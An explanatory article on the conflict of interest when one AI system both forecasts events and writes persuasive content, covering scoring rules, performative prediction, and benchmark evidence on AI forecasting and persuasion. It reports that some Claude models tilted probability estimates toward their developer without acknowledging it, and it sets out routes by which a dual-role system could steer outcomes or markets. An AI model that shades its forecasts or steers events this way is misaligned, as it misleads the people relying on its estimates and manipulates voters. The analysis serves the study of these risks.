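# Conflicts of interest when one AI system both forecasts events and produces persuasive content

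## What is the conflict of interest?

A conflict of interest arises when one AI system, or one company, both estimates how likely an event is and publishes material that could change the event or what people believe about it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do both jobs. Suppose a city is about to hold a referendum on a new tram line. An AI system estimates that the measure has a 60% chance of passing, and it also writes articles and social media posts about the tram. If voters read the posts, the system can influence the result it is forecasting. If somebody wants the posts to win votes, the published forecast may not be the system's honest estimate.

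A forecast here is a probability for an event that has not yet happened. The principal is the person or body that asks for the forecast and relies on it. In the example, this is the city's finance office, which has to draw up a budget before the vote. The operator is the company or person who runs the AI system and profits from its use. Persuasive content means text, images, video or conversation that can change what people believe or do, whether or not it is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people deal with AI-generated content every day and regards much of its influence as harmless or useful. It reserves "manipulation" for changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. An accurate article about tram fares is persuasive content if it changes how people vote, and it can create the conflict without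 deceiving anyone. A dual-role system is an AI model, or several models under one operator, that both forecasts events and produces persuasive content about them.

The definition of a conflict of interest used here comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often have ties to drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or recognition, will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. Most secondary interests are legitimate within limits. For the forecaster of the referendum, the primary interest is an accurate probability for the finance office. The secondary interest might be a campaign's fee, a larger readership, or a better record for accuracy than the forecasts deserve. Any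 of these would give the operator a standing reason to depart from its duty, and that is a conflict of interest even if the operator never does so.

An operator that forecasts for the finance office and writes for the Yes campaign might reply that it owes both clients its best work. The National Academies would call this a conflict of obligation, a clash between two duties when neither clearly comes first. Whether it is called a conflict of obligation or a conflict of interest makes little difference to the finance office, because the office asked for a probability and the campaign's victory was not part of that request.

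A conflict of interest is judged by the situation rather than by motives because outsiders can seldom establish a motive, as the National Academies point out, and the people who depend on a professional's judgment often cannot tell whether it was sound until the damage has happened. Both problems are worse when the judgment is a probability. If the tram measure passes, forecasts of 60% and 70% both look reasonable, and a single result cannot show which of the two the forecaster believed.

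An operator has interests in the ordinary sense, but an AI model's "interest" can only mean what its training rewards or the leanings that training has left in its answers. Training may reward a behaviour that the resulting model doesn't adopt. A model may also lean one way without its operator having intended or even noticed it.

### How scoring makes honesty pay

Forecasters had reasons to shade their numbers long before AI. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters were "playing the system", that is, choosing the forecast that would earn the best mark over the one they believed. The remedy was a score that gives them no reason to. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier loss is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is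 better. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for both outcomes, so its figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.) For the referendum forecast of 60%:

- if the measure passes, the loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16;
- if it fails, the loss is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36.

A forecaster who really believes in the 60% therefore expects to lose 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Suppose that the same forecaster publishes 70% instead. The two possible losses become 0.09 and 0.49, and the expected loss rises to 0.25. Publishing 100% would raise it to 0.40. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects to lose

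p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term is the expected loss of an honest forecast, as *U-Calibration* (2023), a paper on forecasting theory, also states. It measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't reduce it by changing the report. The second term is the extra expected loss from misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper when every other report gives a worse one. The Brier loss and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that this score, with its sign reversed, is the loss that developers use to train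 large language models on text. They also suggest proper scoring rules as a training objective for an AI system that only makes predictions. The guarantee of honesty and its conditions therefore matter for AI systems as much as for weather offices.

One of those conditions is that the true chance stays at 60% whatever the system reports. John McCarthy listed this assumption in 1956, writing that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the predicted event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij quote the passage in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) and observe that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event. The assumption is safe for weather, because forecasting rain doesn't cause it. It fails when a system forecasts a vote and also writes articles for the voters. If the articles raised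 the measure's true chance to 90%, an honest forecast would have an expected loss of only 0.09. Even without the articles, publishing the forecast may change the vote. Researchers call a forecast that influences the event it predicts a performative prediction.

Scoring rules also rest on the assumption that the forecaster cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls this patently false in many real uses of forecasts, because experts consulted on a decision often have their own preferences about it. An outside stake is anything other than the accuracy score that a forecaster or operator gains from an outcome or a belief, such as a fee, a client's victory or winnings from a bet.

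### Four routes between the roles

When one AI system both forecasts events and produces persuasive content, the two roles can corrupt each other in four ways. The content can influence the event being forecast. It can also influence the beliefs of people who bet on the forecast, act on it or judge it. The forecast can also be used to persuade. Finally, the task of persuading can bias the forecast.

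When a system's content can influence an event, the system can improve its forecast score by making the outcome it considers likely even more likely. If its articles in favour of the tram bring out enough supporters to pass the measure, its forecast of 60% loses 0.16 where it might have lost 0.36. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies a similar problem in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and read the prices as probabilities. One of its examples is a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can also affect it. In the paper's model, two players trade in such a market and then take part in a vote that determines what their trades are worth. A dual-role system doesn't vote, so its influence on the outcome depends on how well its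 content persuades other people.

An operator could also profit from content that doesn't change the vote. A misleading article might convince traders that the tram measure will fail, and the operator could then buy contracts at the lower price and sell them once it recovered. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) counts spreading false information outside a market as a way of manipulating it. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, an online collection, describes a similar case. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a survey that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. Nobody could confirm that the poll had taken place. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before finishing the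 day at 70. It is uncertain whether anyone meant to profit. A statement on the pollster's behalf denied any aim of moving the market, and the political scientist Michael McDonald thought the main motive was more likely mischief.

The conflict can arise without money. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is rewarded for convincing other forecasters of something false, because their accuracy falls and the liar looks better by comparison. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that malicious actors could also mislead AI forecasters by publishing false or misleading web pages for them to retrieve as evidence. Persuasive content could also influence whoever decides whether a forecast came true. That judge has no discretion over the official count in a referendum, but has a good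 deal over whether the campaign "damaged the mayor", and a series of articles could determine the answer.

A forecast can itself be persuasive. In Boutilier's example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and will rent the hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner or takes a small kickback. If the mayor's threshold is 65% and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 60%, reporting 66% secures the booking and adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to the expected Brier loss. Because the Brier penalty is the square of the exaggeration, a small exaggeration adds little to the expected loss, and a modest outside stake can outweigh it when a few percentage points would change the decision.

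In the referendum, the people to persuade are voters and donors, who can see from the published probability which side is winning. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises the same concern about election markets, where a trader with enough money has a reason to push the price if prices influence what voters believe. The suspicion is old. A reader's comment beneath *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems* quotes Rhode and Strumpf as saying that newspapers in the first half of the twentieth century periodically carried charges that partisans were manipulating betting odds to create a bandwagon. The quotation does not establish how many of these charges were true.

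The weather forecaster with a relative in the banquet trade still knows that the real figure is 60%, but a model whose persuasive work biases its forecasts may have no separate, accurate estimate. A model asked to make the case for the tram may collect arguments for it, give them too much weight and arrive at 70% as its actual estimate. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's leanings can bias a probability. In its test, a user mentioned a possible investment in a named AI company and then asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. The company's name should not affect the answer, but Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was one of Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini showed a slight bias against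 Google.

Some of the models may have thought the question was about the named company's own prospects, which would make the name relevant. Betley and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the company appeared only as a tag at the end of a quoted tweet and the question was about any company at all. Two Claude models still favoured Anthropic. Claude's reasoning on the investment question often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely acknowledged that the conflict had affected the estimate. These tests did not ask for persuasive content, so they are only indirectly relevant to the referendum. They do show that a forecast can tilt towards an outcome the model appears to favour, even without a bet, a fee or an instruction to skew the number.

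### One model, two models, or an outside stake

Which routes are open depends on who does the forecasting and the writing, and on what else the operator stands to gain.

When one model does both tasks, all four routes are open. The same learned parameters produce the probability and the articles, and a single conversation may contain both. Persuasion can most easily distort a forecast without any human decision in this arrangement, because an instruction to argue for the tram may still be in the model's context when it estimates the tram's chances. The operator may be as unaware of the distortion as the finance office.

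An operator can instead run two models, one that forecasts and one that writes. If neither sees the other's instructions or output, the persuasive task can't directly influence the forecast. But the operator can still order articles that suit a forecast it has already published, release them when they will unsettle a market, or generate several forecasts and publish the one that helps a campaign. It can also adjust the forecasting model until it produces numbers that a client likes. And if that model searches the web for evidence, it may retrieve the writing model's articles and treat them as independent reporting, which would skew the forecast without anyone intending it. Polymarket, a prediction market, already combines the two functions by showing odds beside AI-written news timelines, as the Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket calls itself News 2.0. Its AI is feeding users fabrications*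 (2026) describes.

In either set-up, the operator may also have an outside stake, which changes what it wants. An operator that profits only from accuracy has no reason to care about trams themselves, and it gains if the vote goes the way its forecast leans. An operator with a client in the No campaign wants the measure to fail even though its own published forecast gives it a 60% chance of passing, and the client's fee may be worth far more than a good Brier loss. Such a stake gives the operator a motive to use all four routes. Using the forecast to persuade does not require a writing model, since Boutilier's weather forecaster never published an article.

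*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method meant to produce a "disinterested" predictor, one with no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The term describes only the model, which could still work for an operator who has bet on the referendum. The paper's safety argument does not cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm.

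## How good are current AI systems at forecasting and at persuading?

The conflict of interest matters in practice only if AI systems are reasonably good at both forecasting and persuading. Voters have no reason to listen to a forecaster with a poor record, and unpersuasive articles can't help a forecast come true. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best human ones, and chatbots were better than expert humans at changing people's minds in written conversation.

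### Forecasting

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Its questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from published series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half are "market questions", taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The market questions often concern one-off events, so they are more like a referendum on a tram line.

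The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when the p-value is below 0.05. Failing to find a significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

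AI systems drew level with superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a provisional list for those questions by July. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April superforecasters still led the nearest AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. Cassi's system has since become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

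The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. To compare them with AI forecasts on later questions, the institute uses a statistical adjustment that it says grows less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but seems to have published no results by early December.

Besides disputing the date, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and revise do better. It also objects that some market questions, such as which of two footballers will score more goals at the World Cup, require little of the judgment that decision-makers pay for. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the argument because it sells superforecasters' services, but both points hold regardless.

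One serious criticism of AI forecasters is that they may be copying market prices. ForecastBench includes a recent market price with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much the benchmark's entries improve on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. This was a hard test because it used a price ten days newer than the one in the question. But about three-quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than repeating the older price would have.

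ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 for answering 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 for repeating the price unchanged. These baselines have a simpler set-up than Cassi's, which searches for news and combines several models.

Superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some of their written reasoning refers to them. Copying the prices is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the best AI systems match superforecasters, but stronger evidence against the claim that either group's forecasts contain much information that the prices don't. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to beating the market.

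Relying on market prices also makes an AI forecaster easier to mislead. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. One of the system's forecasts relied heavily on market-based trackers, according to its own explanation. If a misleading article pushed down the price of a contract on the tram measure, such a forecaster would probably lower its probability too.

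Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving bots and professional forecasters the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Metaculus reports that 173 bots took part in spring 2026, and that the ten best competed as a team against ten professionals on 99 questions. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37) on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the humans were more accurate. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' score was −20.03.

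*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported an even closer result. The bot team scored −0.26, a gap too small to show who was better (p = 0.935). Individual professionals kept more of an edge. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier seasons, which the professionals mostly won by a large margin, but that margin has since disappeared.

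Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. De Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), thought they were close. On 20 August a bot was leading Metaculus's summer cup, an open contest between people and machines. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the bot's ranking can be checked on the public leaderboard. Most of this evidence concerns questions resolved within months, the usual horizon for a referendum forecast.

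### Persuasion

AI systems are clearly better than people at persuasion, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

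In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters, and most could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
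| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | An instruction to persuade with information | about 13 |

The researchers also estimated the effect of each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, since averages could hide a few exceptional individuals. No one's estimated effect was above the AI average.

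The AI's advantage depended on how fast it wrote. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the persuasive effect closely tracked the number of claims, regardless of their accuracy.

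In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people in total. One experiment was on whether to raise the US minimum wage, and the other was on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. On tuition, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share in favour by 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots lowered support by 13.6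 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement.

The minimum-wage comparison is the weaker of the two because a technical fault blanked out the advertisement and Chen and colleagues had to adapt a figure from an earlier study. A seven-turn conversation also usually takes longer than a one-minute video, so the results can't show which persuades more in the same amount of a voter's time. They do show that a chatbot can be more persuasive than the kind of message campaigns already pay for.

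The second experiment compared newer models with one another and did not include an advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 had the smallest, at 11.8. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 fell in between. Across both experiments, Chen and colleagues report only one conversation in which a model declined to argue its assigned side.

The two research groups disagree about why AI persuades. Chen and colleagues tried the same information-heavy instruction that Hackenburg's group used and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also found that conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The speed limit in Hackenburg's experiment is good evidence that fast, long replies matter, but the evidence that factual claims cause persuasion is weaker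 because it is correlational.

### Choosing a message by forecasting its effect

Forecasting can help with persuasion when a model predicts how people will react to a message before anyone sends it. An operator can have a model draft twenty articles about the tram, ask it how voters would respond to each, and publish the one it predicts will be most effective. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested this ability in a 2026 *Nature* study. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was given descriptions of imaginary respondents along with the experiments' messages and questions, and estimated how those people would answer. The researchers used the difference between its estimates for two messages as the predicted effect.

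In *AI Forecasting*, an earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects, equal to or better than human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result. The correlation was lower for a second collection, made up of "megastudies", which are very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Comparing many treatments is closer to an operator's choice between twenty drafts, and GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled expert forecasts.

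GPT-4 also overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, according to an article on the study by Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology. This matters much less for choosing a message than for forecasting a vote. Suppose that three drafts would raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The operator would still pick the best draft, but a forecast based on the model's figure would predict twice the campaign's real effect.

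Newer models show a similar pattern in a different field. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models how proposed changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the proposed changes, but its predictions captured about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects, the opposite of GPT-4's error. Three of the models had also written the proposals, and they were no more optimistic about their own than about the others'. This is mildly reassuring about whether a model would overrate its own articles, although proposing a change to a program doesn't involve arguing for a side.

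Predicting the average effect of a message is easier than reproducing what particular people think. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) describes a study in which "digital twins", AI models of specific people, failed to replicate those people's views. An operator could therefore choose a good article for a city as a whole but misjudge which version to send to each neighbourhood.

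To study misuse, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media content most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination posts and still help someone find the most damaging ones in an existing set, and concludes that safeguards may also have to cover ranking and targeting. A dual-role system has the same gap if its writing model has strict rules but its forecasting model will score any text it receives.

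Ranking messages by their effect on an election is harder than ranking them by their effect on survey answers. It requires a conditional forecast, such as the chance that the tram measure passes if the campaign runs a given article. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting first among the field's remaining challenges.

### A prediction that AI would stop near the human level

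The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They reasoned that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance in the events themselves, which no forecaster can remove, and that skilled humans are already close to the limit. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes their argument.

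The forecasting half of the claim has held so far. The 2026 comparisons show parity between AI and human forecasters, which is what one would expect if humans were already near the limit, but also if AI were passing the human level on its way up. Alexander expects to have a good idea of which is right over the next year. Metaculus's overall score won't be enough to tell, because its questions range from elections to car deliveries. In the spring, the bot team did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for an election, and better on numerical ones, though both samples were small.

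The claim about persuasion is harder to judge, because nobody in these experiments had to act seriously against their own interest. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little, and many people are glad to support a children's charity. The results are still evidence against the broader idea that human persuaders are near the limit of what is possible. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that the AI won only by writing more and faster, and that it was no better than a coached debater at the same pace, but an operator has no reason to slow its chatbot down.

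### From a survey answer to an event

Influence benefits a dual-role system only if it changes the event or a belief that someone acts on. Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after a conversation, and the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

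The other limit on a chatbot's influence is the number of people it reaches. Suppose that 200,000 people will vote on the tram and that a forecaster expects 50.8% of them to vote Yes, with a standard error of three points. The measure then has about a 60% chance of passing. The day before the vote, a chatbot holds full conversations with 4,000 voters and raises support among them by 15 percentage points, a typical figure in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. If all 600 converts would otherwise have voted No, the expected Yes vote rises to 51.1%, and the chance of passing rises to about 64%. If the same conversations had taken place months earlier and their effect had faded as Hackenburg's did, the chance would have risen by less than one percentage point.

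Even the larger figure is generous, because it depends on people voting as they answer surveys, the No campaign having no chatbot of its own, and 4,000 voters sitting through a long political chat. Hackenburg's participants talked for a median of 14 minutes, but they were volunteers who received about £12 an hour. Chen and colleagues point out that mass posting on social media could reach many more people, but neither team tested it.

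Far fewer conversations might be enough when the outcome depends on a small group, such as a council committee or the traders in a thinly traded prediction market. Members of such groups are likely to know more about the subject than the average survey participant, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew the issue well.

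## When does a forecast change the event it is about?

A forecast can influence an event even if nobody publishes a persuasive article alongside it. If voters read that the tram measure has a 60% chance of passing, some may decide that their side needs their vote and others that it doesn't. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasts reliable (both points are recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*).

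In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy with a parable about a solvent bank. Depositors hear a rumour that the bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. The withdrawals cause the bank to fail, which makes the rumour true.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a forecaster who foresees such a reaction can still publish a correct forecast of prices. In a separate paper that year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, in which voters may join the side that is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the one behind (an underdog effect). All three thought a correct public forecast was possible in principle, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

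### Forecasts that are still correct after publication

When a forecaster publishes a probability p for an event, f(p) is the probability of the event after publication. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

Suppose that the tram measure has a 60% chance of passing if no forecast appears, and that some voters like to back a winner. Every ten points by which the published forecast exceeds 50% add two points to the true chance:

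f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2(p − 0.5).

Publishing 60% raises the true chance to 62%, so the forecast is slightly too low. Publishing 62.5% leads to a true chance of 62.5%, which is the fixed point. If voters favour the underdog instead and the effect is the same size, the fixed point is about 58.3%. Either number would serve the finance office well, but the forecaster has to know how voters will react in order to find it.

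Simon's argument that a fixed point exists can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

The line can also touch the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

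f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. The bank will probably survive if the published forecast is 10% and probably collapse if it is 90%. Even if the newspaper understood its readers perfectly, it would have to choose one of the three forecasts, and its choice would set the bank's probability of collapse. An owner who had bet against the bank could publish 90%, and the forecast would be correct. Readers could not detect the motive from the newspaper's accuracy record, because the expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%.

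The fixed point at 60% is a tipping point. A forecast of 50% leads to a true chance of 47.6%, and one of 70% leads to 71.8%. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match the chance created by the previous one, a forecast that started below 60% would move towards 10%, and one that started above 60% would move towards 90%. A small, honest error near 60% could therefore determine whether the bank is likely to fail.

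Several fixed points can exist only if people react strongly to the forecast. If a ten-point change in the forecast always moves the true chance by less than ten points, as in the tram example, there is only one fixed point.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%, and assume that distancing always works. A forecast of 80% then prevents the outbreak, and a forecast of 20% allows it. The line in Simon's square jumps from top to bottom without touching the diagonal. If the officials became gradually more likely to act as the forecast rose, the line would cross the diagonal and there would be a fixed point again. Forecasters can also avoid the problem with a conditional forecast, which gives one probability for each policy.

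### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought these questions into machine learning and distinguished two goals a developer might have. A model is performatively stable, or a fixed point, if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own predictions helped produce. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss once its effect on the data is counted, and such a model is usually not a fixed point.

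Their illustration is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, it is equivalent to the tram referendum with bandwagon voters. The stable forecast is 62.5%, as before, while the optimal one is 66.7%. Publishing 66.7% raises the true chance only to 63.3%, so the optimal forecast exaggerates by more than three points. It still has a slightly lower expected Brier loss than the stable forecast (0.2333 against 0.2344), because publishing it moves the true chance further from 50% and so makes the result easier to predict.

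A forecaster can reduce the loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the forecast to the world as it currently is, and steering means moving the world to where the loss is smaller. In the tram example, replacing the stable forecast with the optimal one would add about 0.0017 to the expected loss if voters went on behaving as they did, but their reaction to the new forecast reduces the loss by about 0.0028.

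Developers often retrain a model on recent data when its accuracy slips, and this tends to lead to the stable forecast. If the city could hold the same referendum repeatedly and the forecaster always published the chance observed last time, the forecasts would go from 60% to 62%, then 62.4%, then 62.48%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way if the loss function is curved and smooth enough and the population doesn't react too strongly. Without those conditions, it can fail to settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to algorithms that minimise regret, or how much worse they do than the best single model chosen with hindsight.

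An optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can check stability with data from the model in use, but can confirm that a model is optimal only by knowing how people would react to every other model. Most forecasters lack that knowledge, but an operator that both forecasts and persuades may already be collecting some of it if it tests which messages move voters.

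A stable forecast can still do harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model receives never contradict it. If a newspaper publishes a 90% chance that a bank will collapse, and the bank then collapses, the newspaper has no reason in its data to think it did anything wrong.

### How far one company can move people

A forecast has more influence on an event when more people rely on it. Morgenstern distinguished a monopoly forecaster from several competing ones. A traffic app that most drivers use can fill a side road by predicting that it will be clear, while the same prediction from an app with few users would hardly change the traffic.

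Hardt and colleagues introduced a measure of this influence in *Performative Power* (2022). Take a company's current behaviour and an alternative that it could adopt. For each person, work out how much the alternative would be expected to change some outcome, such as a click or a vote, and average over everyone. Performative power is the largest average that any of the available alternatives produces:

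PP = max over alternatives a of (1/n) Σ E|z₀(i) − zₐ(i)|,

where n is the number of people, z₀(i) is person i's outcome under the current behaviour and zₐ(i) is the outcome under alternative a. If the most effective change a news app could make would alter the vote of one user in a hundred, its performative power over the vote would be 0.01.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured something similar for search engines. A search ranking is a kind of prediction, since it orders results by their estimated relevance to the user. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and over five months the researchers collected about 57,000 queries. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, it received 42% fewer clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. When the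 extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the reduction was 66%. The effect of position seemed even larger on Bing, but there were too few Bing searches for a precise estimate.

These figures are a lower bound on what Google could do, because the researchers tried only a few mild rearrangements. But clicking takes almost no effort, and people may click on whatever comes first without changing their minds. An older study of search advertising, which *Performative Power* reanalyses, found a smaller effect, with an advertisement in the first slot drawing 21% more clicks than one in the second.

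The experiment was prompted by an antitrust case involving a conflict of interest much like that of an AI system that both forecasts and persuades. Google ranked comparison-shopping services and also owned one. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion because Google had demoted rival services in its search results and shown its own in a prominent box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

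### Election forecasts and turnout

For referendums, the closest evidence comes from research on election forecasts. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, told 4,151 Americans about an invented Senate race and presented the same polling in different forms. People who read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those who saw the equivalent probability, an 87% chance of winning, expected a landslide of 64.6%. About 9% of those who saw only a probability seem to have mistaken it for the vote share.

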